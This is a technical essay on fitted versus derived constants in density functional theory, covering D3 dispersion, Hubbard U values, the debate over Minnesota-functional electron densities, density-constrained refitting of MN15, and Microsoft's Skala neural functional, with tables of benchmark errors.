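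Becke's molecules were small, and an error per bond that hardly shows in them can add up along the chain of a larger hydrocarbon. B3LYP also lacks dispersion, the weak attraction between atoms that arises from their fluctuating charges and matters more in larger molecules. Chemists usually add it afterwards with a formula such as Stefan Grimme's D3, which is partly derived and partly fitted. At long range the leading term for each pair of atoms is −C₆/R⁶, where R is their distance. This form comes from physics, C₆ depends only on the atoms and their positions, and the fit cannot rescale the term. At short range the functional already includes some of the attraction, so D3 damps the correction using two fitted constants. A third fitted constant scales a shorter-ranged term. Weymuth, Proppe and Reiher (2018), in *Statistical Analysis of Semiclassical Dispersion Corrections*, repeated the fit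 for several functionals. For PBE, the third constant moved from 0.79 to 1.09 while the average error barely changed, from 0.50 to 0.49 kilocalories per mole, so the reference data hardly determine it. Yet for a ball of 60 carbon atoms held in a large hydrocarbon clamp, some sets of constants gave energies that differed by several tens of kilocalories per mole.

### The Hubbard U

The electrostatic term EH includes a repulsion of each electron with itself. The exact Exc cancels this self-interaction, but approximations cancel only part of it. The remainder shrinks as an electron spreads out, so approximate functionals tend to spread electrons over too many atoms. The error is worst for the compact d and f orbitals of metals such as iron and nickel. One symptom is that the calculated band gap, the energy separating a solid's filled electron states from its empty ones, is too small. *Extensive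 Benchmarking of DFT+U Calculations for Predicting Band Gaps* (Kirchner-Hall, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) reports that the gap is usually underestimated by about 40 per cent in semiconductors and insulators. Hybrids reduce this error, but they require a very large amount of computation for solids.

DFT+U is a cheaper remedy. It adds to the energy a term

E(U) = (U/2) Σ n(1 − n),

in which n is the occupation, between 0 and 1, of each localized orbital that the user chooses to correct. The term is zero for an orbital that is empty or full, and largest for one that is half full. With U = 4 electronvolts (eV), a half-full orbital costs an extra 0.5 eV, or about 12 kilocalories per mole. Electrons therefore tend to settle on one atom.

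Many researchers choose U so that some calculated property matches its measured value. The Materials Project, a large public database of computed materials, fitted its U values to measured formation energies. Moore, Horton and colleagues (2022), in *High-throughput determination of Hubbard U and Hund J values*, set out to replace these fitted values with calculated ones, and calculated U for more than 2,000 oxides. The table compares the fitted and calculated values, and shows how much the calculated values vary across compounds.

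| Metal | Calculated U (eV) | U fitted to formation energies (eV) |
|---|---|---|
| Vanadium | 3.1 ± 0.7 | 3.25 |
| Manganese | 4.1 ± 0.7 | 3.9 |
| Cobalt | 4.4 ± 1.5 | 3.32 |
| Iron | 4.1 ± 1.3 | 5.3 |
| Nickel | 5.3 ± 0.8 | 6.2 |
| Chromium | 2.4 ± 0.5 | 3.7 |
| Molybdenum | 1.9 ± 0.3 | 4.38 |
| Tungsten | 1.5 ± 0.2 | 6.2 |

For vanadium and manganese, it makes little difference whether U is fitted or calculated, but for tungsten the fitted value is four times the calculated one. If the calculated value is roughly the right size to correct the self-interaction error, most of the fitted U for tungsten must be compensating for something else.

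Moore and colleagues make this objection in general terms. A calculation may disagree with experiment for many reasons, and a fitted U compensates for all of them together, so a value that reproduces one property may not reproduce another. Fitting also needs data, so it can't be done for a material nobody has made. Fitted values don't transfer well between materials either, because the appropriate U depends on the atom's surroundings. The calculated values for iron vary by more than 1 eV from one oxide to another.

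### One property against another in barium titanate

Barium titanate shows how choosing U for one property can make another wrong. At low temperature its crystal is slightly distorted from a cube, which gives it a permanent electric polarization. Yang, Timrov and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Hubbard parameters from linear-response theory and a Hartree-Fock-based approach*, calculated U for the titanium d orbitals in two ways and obtained about 6 eV and about 0.3 eV. The larger value gave a band gap 13 per cent too small, and the smaller value gave one 31 per cent too small. But when they let the atoms move, the larger value produced a perfect cube with no polarization, while the smaller one kept the distortion. Neither value was fitted, but anybody fitting U to the band gap would prefer the larger one and so wrongly predict a crystal with no polarization.

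The cause is partly a missing term. A large U holds electrons on the titanium atoms, but the distortion depends on titanium and oxygen sharing some of them. Yang and his co-authors therefore added a second constant, V, that favours sharing between neighbouring atoms. The calculated band gap then agreed very well with experiment both for a large U with a small V and for a small U with a large V, but only the first combination also gave the size and shape of the crystal accurately. A researcher fitting both constants to the gap alone could not have known which combination was better.

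### Calculating U from linearity

The usual way to calculate U relies on the fact that the exact energy follows a straight line as the number of electrons in a system goes from one whole number to the next. With half an electron added on average, for example, the energy is halfway between its values for none and one added. Approximate functionals instead give a curve that sags below the line, which is another form of the self-interaction error. The added term in DFT+U raises the energy between whole numbers by an amount proportional to U, so the right U cancels the sag.

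Measuring the sag directly is impractical because it would mean forcing an atom's occupation to a series of values. In linear response, the program instead shifts the potential on one atom slightly, by up to 0.2 eV in the calculations of Moore and his co-authors, and records how much the occupation changes. Part of the change would happen even if the electrons did not interact, so the program also records the response before the other electrons have adjusted. For a single atom, U is the difference between the inverses of the two responses. Suppose a shift of 0.1 eV removes 0.05 electrons before the other electrons adjust and 0.02 after. The shift per electron is then 2 eV before and 5 eV after, so U is 3 eV.

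This procedure uses no measurements of the material. Moore and colleagues call it systematic because it derives U from the size of the error U is meant to correct, and predictive because it works for materials without data. Kirchner-Hall and colleagues accept that the resulting band gap may differ from the measured one, but expect a more accurate description of the material overall. On this view, a calculated U makes DFT+U a first-principles method again. The argument resembles the one for exact constraints, but its support is weaker because the straight line is a property of a whole system, while U acts on chosen orbitals of one atom inside a crystal. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the interpretation is only approximate there.

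### How far calculated values agree

Different ways of calculating U should agree if they measure the same thing. Yang and colleagues compared linear response with a method based on Hartree–Fock theory. The two agreed to within 0.3 eV for the oxides of manganese, cobalt and nickel, but differed by about 1.5 eV for iron oxide. The team traced the iron result to the pseudopotentials, which simplify the description of the inner electrons and here also supplied the orbitals. With a different set of pseudopotentials, the two methods agreed for iron oxide but differed by as much as 1.8 eV for nickel oxide.

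Zinc oxide is a more serious failure. Linear response gave a U above 100 eV for the zinc d orbitals, while the other method gave about 16. These orbitals are full, so their occupation hardly changes when the potential on them is shifted, and U is calculated from the inverse of that response, which is enormous when the response is close to zero. Even the absurdly large U raised the band gap only from 0.7 to 1.9 eV, well short of the measured 3.3, because the zinc d electrons do not determine the gap.

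Carta, Timrov and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging constrained random-phase approximation and linear response theory for computing Hubbard parameters*, compared linear response with a third method, which calculates how much the other electrons weaken the repulsion within the chosen orbitals. They applied both methods to a copper fluoride and an iron oxide, using identical orbitals. When the orbitals covered both the metal and its neighbours, the two methods' U values for the metal differed by less than 3 per cent. When only the metal orbitals were included, which is closer to what most users do, linear response gave much the same U, but the third method gave very small values and, by one definition, a negative one for iron.

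Some of this disagreement is harmless. U multiplies a function of the occupations, which depend on how the orbitals are defined, so different orbitals can have different values of U without conflict as long as the predicted properties agree. But the predictions often differ. In tests on 20 compounds, Kirchner-Hall and her co-authors found that band gaps were extremely sensitive to the type of orbital, and they obtained the best agreement with experiment after making the orbitals of neighbouring atoms independent of one another. In barium titanate, linear response worked best without a U on the oxygen atoms, whereas the Hartree–Fock-based method worked best with one.

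These choices can reintroduce fitting if a researcher tries both types of orbital, with and without a correction on oxygen, and keeps whichever combination gives the measured gap. Researchers can avoid this by making the choices before looking at the material in question. Carta and colleagues recommend one well-defined set of orbitals that different programs can share, which would at least make values of U comparable between programs.

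### The source of a constant

Casida sorts electronic-structure methods by how many constants they contain. Methods that start directly from the Schrödinger equation need only the electron's mass and charge and Planck's constant. Density functionals add several constants for the whole periodic table, and semi-empirical methods add several for each element. The count is useful because refitting a constant for every element or compound gives more chances to hide an error. But a calculated U for tungsten and a fitted one count the same, although their values differ by a factor of four.

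Whether a constant was fitted or derived also determines which results count as tests. The one-quarter hybrid's performance on 19 molecules is a stronger test than B3PW91's agreement with the energies Becke fitted, even though the two functionals use similar shares of exact exchange. A derived constant isn't always better, as zinc oxide shows, but its derivation can explain the failure. A full shell barely responds to a push, and a user can check for full shells before starting. A fitted constant comes with no comparable warning, and neither would a constant that corrects an AI judge's scores if it came only from a fit to human labels.

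## The Minnesota functionals: better energies, worse electron densities

B3LYP has three constants fitted to energies. Donald Truhlar's group at the University of Minnesota fitted 29 constants in M06-2X and 59 in MN15. Chemists use these Minnesota functionals widely because they give accurate energies for many kinds of molecules. But a formula with many adjustable constants can produce the right energies in many ways, and some of those ways may give a wrong electron density. In 2017 five researchers argued that this had happened to many of the newer fitted functionals. Researchers then disputed both the evidence for this claim and whether a wrong density matters when the energy is right.

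### Fitting MN15

*MN15* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2016) writes the exchange-correlation energy as a sum with 59 constants. Forty of them multiply products of powers of three variables, which depend on the density at a point, its steepness there and the kinetic energy of the electrons. Eighteen more adjust the correlation energy, nine by rescaling the local-density value and nine by rescaling PBE's gradient correction. The last is the share of exact exchange, which came out at 44 per cent. The other 58 range from −5.1 to 21.9, and no theoretical argument supports their individual values.

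The fitting data were 471 energies of atoms and molecules, plus 10 molecular structures, divided into 32 groups. Yu and colleagues divided the typical error in each group by a tolerance, then fitted the constants to minimize the sum of these ratios, with a small penalty to keep the formula smooth. An error of 0.003 kilocalories per mole in the weak attraction between noble-gas atoms counted as much as an error of 10 in a group of difficult cases. The team adjusted the tolerances by trial and error until accuracy was balanced across the groups, so the tolerances are in effect further fitted constants.

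Yu and colleagues then tested MN15 on the 481 values they had fitted it to and on 823 others, including 492 interaction energies between molecules and the band gaps of 31 semiconductors. Only the results on the 823 can add much evidence of the functional's accuracy, because those values were not used in the fit.

The number of fitted constants is a poor guide to how well a Minnesota functional performs outside the fit. *Structure and dynamics of liquid water from ab initio simulations* (Villard, Bircher and Rothlisberger, 2024) compared 13 of these functionals. M06-2X has the fewest fitted constants of the 13 and MN15 has the most. M06-2X also has the correct uniform-gas limit, a proved property that MN15 lacks. In simulations of liquid water, M06-2X was the best of the 13 and rivalled the most promising functionals of any kind. This is a real success outside the fit, because a liquid is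 quite unlike the small molecules that dominate the fitting data.

### Truhlar's defence

Peverati and Truhlar (2012), in *The quest for a universal density functional*, reject the division of functionals into empirical and non-empirical. They argue that essentially all functionals have empirical elements. Some have fitted constants, some inherit constants from earlier functionals, and some depend on their designers' experience of which constraints or formulas work. They also think there is no unique way to count these elements, and ask whether a functional with a sixth-order polynomial and a fitted share of exact exchange is less empirical than one with an eighth-order polynomial and no exact exchange.

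They also dispute that a large number of constants is enough to explain a good fit. They argue that a formula that leaves out a variable the energy depends on will not fit a broad set of data however many constants it has, so the choice of formula matters more than the number of constants. PBEsol predicts the spacing of atoms in crystals well, and this is usually credited to its exact coefficient for slowly varying densities. They doubt this explanation because their own SOGGA11 has exact coefficients for both exchange and correlation but predicts the spacing poorly.

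SCAN's history supports the first argument, since its designers also chose among formulas and fitted several constants. The second argument is right about what a good fit requires, but it doesn't show that a formula that fits the energies well is close to the exact functional. Several sets of constants may reproduce the energies almost equally well and still give different densities.

### A test on 14 atoms and ions

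Developers had long assumed that a functional with better energies was a better approximation to the exact functional. In *Density functional theory is straying from the path toward the exact functional*, Medvedev, Bushmarinov and colleagues (2017) tested this assumption by examining electron densities. The exact functional gives both the exact energy and the exact density, so an approximation whose energies alone improve may not be getting closer to it. Densities were also a fairly independent test, because developers had fitted hardly any functionals to them.

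They used 128 functionals to calculate the self-consistent densities of 14 atoms and ions with two, four or ten electrons, ranging from neutral neon to neon stripped of eight electrons. Medvedev said in a later talk that the reference densities came from coupled-cluster theory, a demanding wave-function method that is very accurate for so few electrons. The group compared the density, its gradient (how steeply it changes) and its Laplacian (how sharply it curves) with the reference. The gradient and Laplacian are very sensitive to fine ripples. If a false ripple keeps its height but its wavelength halves, the error in the density stays the same, the error in the gradient doubles and the error in the Laplacian quadruples.

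The densities improved until the early 2000s and then, on average, got worse. Medvedev and colleagues blamed functionals "sacrificing physical rigor for the flexibility of empirical fitting". According to *Studies of electron density lead to discovery of disturbing trends* (2017), a press release from their institute, a large fraction of modern functionals did worse than functionals from 1974. Most of the worst modern functionals had about 20 constants, which their designers had tuned to the energies and structures of at most a few hundred molecules. Medvedev asked in the release how functionals could "provide better energies from worse densities".

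Two of the five authors, Jianwei Sun and John Perdew, had designed SCAN, so they had a stake in the result. The original test included negative ions, but the group dropped them after Perdew pointed out that they did not belong there.

### Objections to the choice of systems

Kepp (2017), in *Comment on "Density functional theory is straying from the path toward the exact functional"*, objected that the result rested on a few functionals and some very unusual ions. Nine functionals caused the apparent reversal, nearly all from 2011 and 2012 and from a single research group, while other recent functionals followed the earlier trend of improvement. On a computational chemistry mailing list, Lehtola (2017), in *interesting article in Science on DFT*, had already proposed the less exciting title "Minnesota functionals fail to reproduce electron density in small atoms and cations".

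Ten of the 14 systems have charges between +3 and +8. Their few electrons sit very close to the nucleus, and making such ions takes far more energy than ordinary chemical reactions provide. Six of them have only two electrons, which the Hartree–Fock method describes almost perfectly. Kepp argued that hybrids came top because they contain exact exchange, which gave them an advantage on these two-electron systems.

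However, the failure on unusual ions supports the warning from Kaplan and colleagues that functionals fitted to bonded systems may fail for other kinds of systems, although it does not show that the Minnesota functionals fail in the molecules chemists study.

Kepp's most interesting objection is that Medvedev and colleagues took the density errors from the 14 atoms and ions but the energy errors from published benchmarks of molecules. To compare the two on the same systems, Kepp calculated the energy needed to remove both outer electrons from six of the four-electron ions. For most functionals, the energy error grew in proportion to the density error. For M06-2X it grew only slowly, and Kepp concluded that this functional was very accurate and had ranked low mainly because of the Laplacian. But the slow growth is also compatible with Medvedev's suspicion, since the energies stayed fairly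 good as the densities got worse.

*Quantifying Density Errors in DFT* (Sim, Song and Burke, 2018) gives energies for some of the same ions with two other Minnesota functionals. For removing two electrons from N³⁺, the error is −11 kilocalories per mole with PBE, −38 with M06 and −24 with MN15. M06 and MN15 are less accurate than PBE for the energies of these ions, so bad densities would not be paradoxical. The apparent paradox came partly from comparing good energies for molecules with bad densities for ions.

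Sim and colleagues admire the reply to Kepp from Medvedev's group as a summary of the case for building functionals without fitting, but they point out that this case does not determine how to measure a density error. In one follow-up study they describe, Kurt Brorsen and co-workers looked at the density that builds up between bonded atoms and, like Kepp, found little correlation between errors in energy and errors in density. In another, Ying Wang and co-workers, including Truhlar, found that the newer Minnesota functionals rank better when the calculation uses a smaller, more common set of basis functions, the building blocks used to build the orbitals. Sim and colleagues call this heresy by the traditional standards of quantum chemistry, because it means preferring a less complete calculation to a more complete one.

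Fitting to energies does not always harm the density. *The Best DFT Functional Is the Ensemble of Functionals* describes weighted averages of existing functionals, with weights fitted to energies alone. For 11 molecules and five atoms, these averages had density errors about equal to the median error of their component functionals, and sometimes lower. The fit could only combine existing functionals, so it had much less freedom to produce a strange density than a fit of MN15's 59 constants.

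### Two errors that can cancel

One can calculate separately how much of an energy error comes from a wrong density. Let E be the exact functional, Ẽ the approximation, n the exact density and ñ the self-consistent density of the approximation. Then

functional-driven error = Ẽ[n] − E[n],

density-driven error = Ẽ[ñ] − Ẽ[n].

Their sum is the total error, Ẽ[ñ] − E[n]. Because ñ gives the lowest value of Ẽ, the density-driven error in the energy of a single atom or molecule is never positive. It can therefore cancel a positive functional-driven error. In an energy difference, such as the energy of a reaction, either error can have either sign.

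Sim and colleagues calculated both errors for one- and two-electron systems, for which they had very accurate densities. The table gives some of their results in kilocalories per mole. PBE0 is PBE with a quarter of its exchange replaced by exact exchange. The electron affinity is the energy an atom releases when it gains an electron. The small mismatch in the last row is due to rounding.

| Quantity | Functional | Functional-driven error | Density-driven error | Total error |
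|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy of the hydrogen atom | PBE | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| Energy of the hydrogen atom | MN15 | 2.0 | −1.7 | 0.3 |
| Energy of the helium atom | PBE | 7.5 | −0.7 | 6.8 |
| Energy of the helium atom | MN15 | −7.1 | −3.9 | −11.0 |
| Electron affinity of hydrogen | PBE | 1.5 | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Electron affinity of hydrogen | PBE0 | −5.0 | 5.5 | 0.6 |

PBE gets hydrogen's energy exactly right only because its two errors happen to cancel. MN15's total error is almost as small, but each of its two errors is more than four times as large as PBE's. In helium, MN15's errors have the same sign, so they add up. Derived functionals can also benefit from cancellation, as PBE0 does for the electron affinity, but nobody chose PBE0's constants to produce that cancellation. A fit to energies depends only on the total error, so it favours constants whose errors happen to cancel in the fitting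 data.

A possible example is the energy barrier for a chlorine atom taking a hydrogen atom from methane. Sim and colleagues use the Hartree–Fock density in place of the exact one, which is hard to obtain for most molecules. MN15's error for the barrier is 0.3 with its own density and 5.6 with the Hartree–Fock density. PBE's errors are −7.8 and −4.1. If the Hartree–Fock density is close to the exact one, MN15's error of 0.3 is the sum of a functional-driven error of about 5.6 and a density-driven error of about −5.3. MN15 would then have a smaller total error than PBE but a larger functional-driven error.

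These estimates are rough. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Analyzing density-driven errors* that the error found with the Hartree–Fock density can be smaller than the true functional-driven error. Researchers still disagree about why that density improves so many barriers. Nevertheless, Sim and colleagues also suspect that fitted functionals offset one error with the other in some of these cases, as one would expect from fitting to data.

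Accepting worse densities for better energies can also distort the fit itself. *Density sensitivity of empirical functionals* (2020) gives a toy example with the hydrogen molecular ion, whose exact functional is known because it has only one electron. The usual fitting procedure, which compares self-consistent energies with reference energies, failed to find that functional. The paper also warns that large density errors can contaminate the data used to fit Grimme's D3 correction, particularly the energies of water clusters. A constant meant to describe dispersion may then partly compensate for a bad density.

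### Choosing a measure of density error

An energy error is a single number, but a density has a value at every point in space, so there are endless ways to summarise its errors. Sim and colleagues illustrate this with M11, a Minnesota functional that ranks badly for helium under Medvedev's measures. M11's density equals the exact density at six distances from the nucleus. If the error is measured only at those distances, M11 has no error and every other functional does worse. The example is deliberately silly, but choosing distances in this way would put any of the 128 functionals first.

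They propose measuring density errors by their effect on the energy, known as the density-driven error. By this measure, they found no evidence that fitted functionals have worse densities. They also concluded that density-driven errors are a small part of the energy error in most calculations, including those for all 14 of Medvedev's atoms and ions.

There are exceptions, and Sim and colleagues offer a test for them. A chemist evaluates the same functional on two different densities, one from the local-density approximation and one from Hartree–Fock. If the energies differ by more than about 2 kilocalories per mole, the density probably matters. Barriers, stretched bonds and electron affinities often exceed this threshold. For one barrier in the reaction of hydroxyl with nitrogen, the difference with PBE is 20 kilocalories per mole, and using the Hartree–Fock density reduces PBE's error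 from −29 to −9.2 kilocalories per mole.

Kim and colleagues tried to find an ordinary measure of density error that would predict the density-driven error. They compared nine functionals and Hartree–Fock on 36 reactions, using several measures, including the average squared difference between densities. None correlated more than slightly with the density-driven error, partly because a reaction energy depends on how the errors in reactants and products differ, which a measure for one molecule cannot capture. Such measures can also include differences with no physical importance. Two PBE calculations of the hydroxyl radical gave clearly different densities, because the unpaired electron can occupy either of two equivalent orbitals without changing the energy.

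These findings make it hard to infer anything about a functional's energies from Medvedev's ranking, but they do not refute the observation that some fitted functionals have unusually inaccurate densities. A measure based on energy also leaves out uses that depend directly on the density, such as calculating a molecule's dipole moment (the separation of its positive and negative charge). Sim and colleagues accept that other measures may suit particular properties better.

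### Refitting MN15 with densities

Two of MN15's designers have since accepted much of the criticism. In *Density Constraints Overcome the Energy–Density Trade-Off in Exchange-Correlation Functionals*, Chen, Truhlar and He (2026) trace the problem to the objective of the fit. A fit to energies alone favors any change that reduces the energy error, regardless of its effect on the density. Energies also constrain the density only weakly, because a small density error has an even smaller effect on the energy.

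Fitting to densities was impractical because it took so much computing. A self-consistent density takes many rounds of calculation, and a fit would need new densities for every molecule each time the constants changed. Chen and colleagues predict the density from a single round. They start from an accurate coupled-cluster density and a set of orbitals that reproduces it. For trial values of the constants, they calculate how strongly the functional would mix each empty orbital into each occupied one, and divide this by the energy gap between the two. If the mixing term is 0.01 hartree and the gap is 0.5 hartree, about 2 per cent of the empty orbital is mixed in. Adding up these changes gives approximately the functional's self-consistent density.

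They kept MN15's formula and refitted its 59 constants to 1,500 reaction energies, allowing only constants that kept the functional's electron densities for 98 molecules within a set distance of the reference densities. The constants enter the formula linearly, so this problem has a single best solution that a program can find reliably. They then fitted a dispersion correction and called the resulting functional DCH-D4.

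Chen and colleagues compare energies by dividing each functional's error on a data set by the typical error of leading hybrids, so a ratio below 1 means a smaller error than is typical of those hybrids. On 19 data sets not used in the fit, the average ratio is 0.96 for DCH-D4 and 1.76 for MN15. The next table gives average density errors, in thousandths of an atomic unit, for the 98 molecules in the constraint and for 145 other atoms and molecules. SCAN0 adds exact exchange to SCAN, ωB97M-V is a leading fitted hybrid, and CF22D is a later functional that uses MN15's formula.

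| Functional | 98 molecules in the constraint | 145 other species |
|---|---|---|
| DCH-D4 | 0.17 | 1.19 |
| ωB97M-V | 0.39 | 1.35 |
| PBE0 | 0.59 | 1.35 |
| SCAN0 | 0.34 | 1.40 |
| B3LYP | 1.35 | 1.81 |
| M06-2X | 0.33 | 2.33 |
| CF22D | 1.38 | 8.07 |
| MN15 | 10.17 | 26.05 |

On the 145 other species, MN15's density error is 22 times DCH-D4's. Medvedev's complaint clearly applies to MN15, in ordinary molecules as well as strange ions, but not to all heavily fitted functionals. ωB97M-V matches PBE0, and M06-2X has much better densities than B3LYP on the 98 molecules, although somewhat worse on the 145 other species. Neither set influenced the constants of M06-2X or B3LYP, so their order really does depend on which molecules one chooses.

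DCH-D4 differs from MN15 in three ways: it has a density constraint, about three times as many fitting data, and a separate dispersion correction. CF22D is a fairer comparison because it uses the same formula, fitted to 6,572 energies without a density constraint. Its average ratio on the held-out energies is 1.09, so the larger set of energies seems to explain much of the improvement over MN15. But its density error is nearly seven times DCH-D4's, which suggests that fitting to more energies does not by itself correct the density. The advantage over ωB97M-V is slight, with ratios of 0.96 and 0.98.

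DCH-D4 is also better at predicting dipole moments and how easily an electric field distorts a molecule, neither of which was in the fit. Its average ratio for these properties is 14 per cent below MN15's and 27 per cent below CF22D's. CF22D does worse than MN15 on them even though its density error is about a third of MN15's. A lower average density error evidently does not guarantee better values for every property that depends on the density.

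Despite the paper's title, some trade-off between energies and densities remains. When Chen and colleagues halved the permitted density error, the actual error on the 98 molecules fell from 0.173 to 0.075 and the ratio for dipole moments fell from 1.075 to 1.000. But the ratio for the fitted energies rose from 0.825 to 0.899. MN15's formula evidently cannot give the best energies and the best densities with the same constants, so somebody still has to decide how much accuracy in one to give up for the other.

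The density constraint is a kind of fitting, and it gives DCH-D4 no new proved property. It works by adding reference data that are harder to match through cancellation of errors. Developers of reward models might do something similar by adding data, such as reworded benchmark items, that a model cannot match just by ranking the original pairs correctly.

### Six energies and eleven densities

In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues trained small neural networks, each with about 2,300 constants, to correct PBE and SCAN. The training data were only four atomization energies, two ionization energies and the densities of 11 atoms, ions and small molecules. To isolate the effect of the densities, they trained one version of each network on the energies alone and another on the energies and densities, and kept everything else the same. The table gives the average error for the atomization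 energies of 103 molecules and the average density error for the 98 molecules used earlier.

| Functional | Atomization energies (kcal/mol) | Density error |
|---|---|---|
| PBE | 14.6 | 1.8 |
| PBE with network, energies only | 11.6 | 2.3 |
| PBE with network, energies and densities | 5.6 | 0.94 |
| SCAN | 3.7 | 0.64 |
| SCAN with network, energies only | 7.1 | 0.75 |
| SCAN with network, energies and densities | 3.3 | 0.29 |

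Training on energies alone made both densities worse, as Medvedev's account would predict. It also nearly doubled SCAN's energy error, whereas training on densities as well reduced it slightly. Adding the densities helped most for molecules unlike the training data. For molecules with bonds between element pairs absent from the training set, it cut the SCAN-based network's error from 9.1 to 2.5 kilocalories per mole.

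The energy-only networks had 2,300 constants and only six energies to fit, so it is not surprising that they generalised badly. The training method also put them at a disadvantage because it calculated energies on fixed orbitals. Chen and colleagues think the networks reduced their training error partly through changes that disturbed the density. Some of the gain then disappeared when a full calculation let the density adjust. A conventional fit that recalculates the orbitals would avoid part of this loss, and one with thousands of energies would constrain the network more. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training on densities helps when energies are scarce, but weaker evidence about fits to large databases.

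## Skala: a neural functional fitted to 400,000 energies

Skala, a neural functional from Microsoft, has 385,217 constants, far more than the networks Chen and colleagues trained, and satisfies few exact constraints by design. On a broad benchmark of molecular energies, it beats every hybrid in the comparison. That result would be surprising if every fitted constant weakened a functional's justification. Because Skala was fitted to about 400,000 accurate energy differences, it is a good test of whether enough data can replace proved properties.

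### A formula with few guarantees

Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, write the exchange-correlation energy as

Exc = −(3/4)(6/π)^(1/3) ∫ [n↑(r)^(4/3) + n↓(r)^(4/3)] f(r) dr,

where n↑ and n↓ are the densities of the electrons of each spin. If f is 1 everywhere, this is the local-density exchange energy. A neural network supplies f, which resembles PBE's enhancement factor but covers correlation as well as exchange.

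The last step of the network confines f to values between 0 and 2, so the energy satisfies the Lieb–Oxford bound for any density. The formula also makes the energies of distant fragments add up correctly and gives the right behaviour as a density is squeezed into an ever smaller volume. SCAN, by comparison, satisfies 17 constraints. Skala's formula does not guarantee that it is exact for the uniform gas, and its training data contain no solids.

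At each point in space, the network starts from the same kinds of ingredients as SCAN: the density, its steepness and the kinetic energy of the Kohn–Sham electrons. The exact functional also depends on the density elsewhere. Hybrids capture some of this dependence through exact exchange, which takes much more computing. Skala instead summarizes the values at the points around each atom, combines the summaries at a single point at the nucleus, and passes the result back to the surrounding points. Without this step, the average error on a small benchmark was about twice as large. The part of the calculation that differs between functionals takes three to six times as long with hybrids as with Skala.

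### Training on fixed densities, then on its own

The training set has 409,424 energy differences, nearly all from coupled-cluster calculations. It includes 118,485 atomization energies and 114,349 energies along reaction paths, as well as ionization energies, weak attractions and the relative energies of different shapes of the same molecule. Skala has about one fitting value for each constant, compared with about eight for MN15. This ratio is evidently a poor guide to how well a functional will work on new molecules.

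Most of the training, a million steps, used fixed densities from B3LYP. The program put each density into the functional, compared the resulting reaction energies with the reference values, and adjusted the network. Calculating self-consistent densities at this stage would have taken too much computing, and many of the calculations would not have converged because an untrained network gives such poor densities. Luise and colleagues also feared that the network would learn to offset errors from the functional itself with errors from the density.

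In use, however, Skala has to find its own density, so a second stage of 20,000 steps trained the network on the self-consistent densities it produced. Because the self-consistent density minimises the energy, a tiny shift in the density leaves the energy almost unchanged. The program can therefore treat the density as fixed when it works out how to adjust the constants, and need not trace their effect through every round of the calculation.

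To check for cancelling errors, the team tracked the dipole moments of 151 molecules outside the training data. For about the first 2,000 steps, some calculations failed to converge. After that, the errors in dipoles and energies fell together. The final dipole error was 4.4 on the benchmark's scale, compared with 7.1 for B3LYP and 5.2 for the best hybrid. In Chen's energy-only networks, by contrast, the densities got worse. Skala's result is good evidence against large-scale cancellation, although a dipole moment summarises only one aspect of a density and the team monitored these dipoles while tuning the procedure.

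### Results on GMTKN55

The standard test is GMTKN55, a collection of 55 sets of molecular energies on which Kaplan and colleagues also compared PBE with BLYP. The sets cover reaction energies, barriers, weak attractions and molecular shapes. The overall score is a weighted average error that gives more weight to sets with small energies. The table shows this score and the errors on some of the individual sets, all in kilocalories per mole.

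| Test | Skala | ωB97M-V | M06-2X | B3LYP | r²SCAN | B97M-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 55 sets, weighted | 2.80 | 3.23 | 4.83 | 6.38 | 7.25 | 5.56 |
| Atomization energies | 1.50 | 2.08 | 3.02 | 3.21 | 3.88 | 2.87 |
| Reactions of varied molecules | 0.48 | 1.06 | 1.19 | 2.60 | 2.19 | 2.27 |
| Reaction barriers | 1.75 | 1.33 | 1.22 | 5.10 | 7.01 | 4.15 |
| Self-interaction problems | 12.68 | 10.75 | 8.67 | 18.05 | 18.17 | 16.27 |
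| Isomers of C₆₀ | 8.16 | 11.85 | 7.86 | 2.40 | 5.32 | 4.85 |
| Artificial molecules (MB16-43) | 2.57 | 14.52 | 15.58 | 25.28 | 14.69 | 35.97 |

Skala has the lowest error on 32 of the 55 sets. It has larger errors than M06-2X on problems where the approximation makes an electron repel itself, which a large share of exact exchange helps to correct. For the isomers of C₆₀, cages of 60 carbon atoms, its error is more than three times B3LYP's. The molecules in Skala's atomization energy data have at most nine atoms other than hydrogen, far fewer than these cages.

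These scores would mean little if the test molecules had also been in the training data. Luise and colleagues therefore removed training reactions containing a molecule with the same atoms bonded in the same pattern as a test molecule. For weak attractions and one set of barriers, they removed a reaction only if it involved the same molecules in the same proportions as a test reaction. They also exempted several data sets, including the water dimer and a set of artificial molecules. Outsiders cannot fully check the overlap because Microsoft has not released most of the data it generated.

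The benchmark may also have influenced the design slightly, since the team reports that a different network architecture overfitted in preliminary tests on Diet GMTKN55, a 100-reaction subset. The energies held back from the training data influenced Skala more directly. Every 25,000 steps, the program compared Skala with older functionals on these energies, then trained more on the kinds of data where Skala was behind. Good results on the held-back energies are therefore weaker evidence than the GMTKN55 score.

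Some recent functionals that vary the share of exact exchange from point to point have a lower error on GMTKN55 than Skala, 2.47 against 2.80, but their designers used parts of GMTKN55 for training. Skala's result is therefore better evidence of accuracy on new molecules.

### The effect of broader data

Skala's accuracy depends on the variety of its training energies, not just their number. Luise and colleagues trained the same network on about 190,000 energies, mostly atomization energies and the energies of adding or removing electrons and protons. On Diet GMTKN55, this version was only about as accurate as functionals of PBE's type. Adding data on reactions and barriers improved accuracy modestly, and adding data on weak attractions and molecular shapes improved it further. Versions trained from different random starting points also gave more similar results as the data became broader.

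Training on broader data also led the network to satisfy a constraint that its formula does not enforce. Exc includes the real kinetic energy minus Ts, the kinetic energy of the imaginary electrons. This difference must be positive, because electrons move faster when they have to avoid each other. In calculations for several atoms, a network trained only on atomization energies largely violated the constraint, while one trained on the full data satisfied it consistently and gave values fairly close to accurate ones.

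This fits Pederson and Burke's suggestion that large sets of accurate data impose constraints implicitly. However, the full data included the total energies of 16 atoms, so the constraint may have emerged only for systems the network was trained on. Skala also uses the kinetic energy of the Kohn–Sham electrons, which lets it move energy between the kinetic and exchange-correlation terms. The exact theory therefore does not strictly fix the difference for a functional of this type. PBE's constraints hold for every density, but a learned constraint is best treated as a test result, since Skala's kinetic term is known to be positive only for the atoms somebody has checked.

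### Artificial molecules

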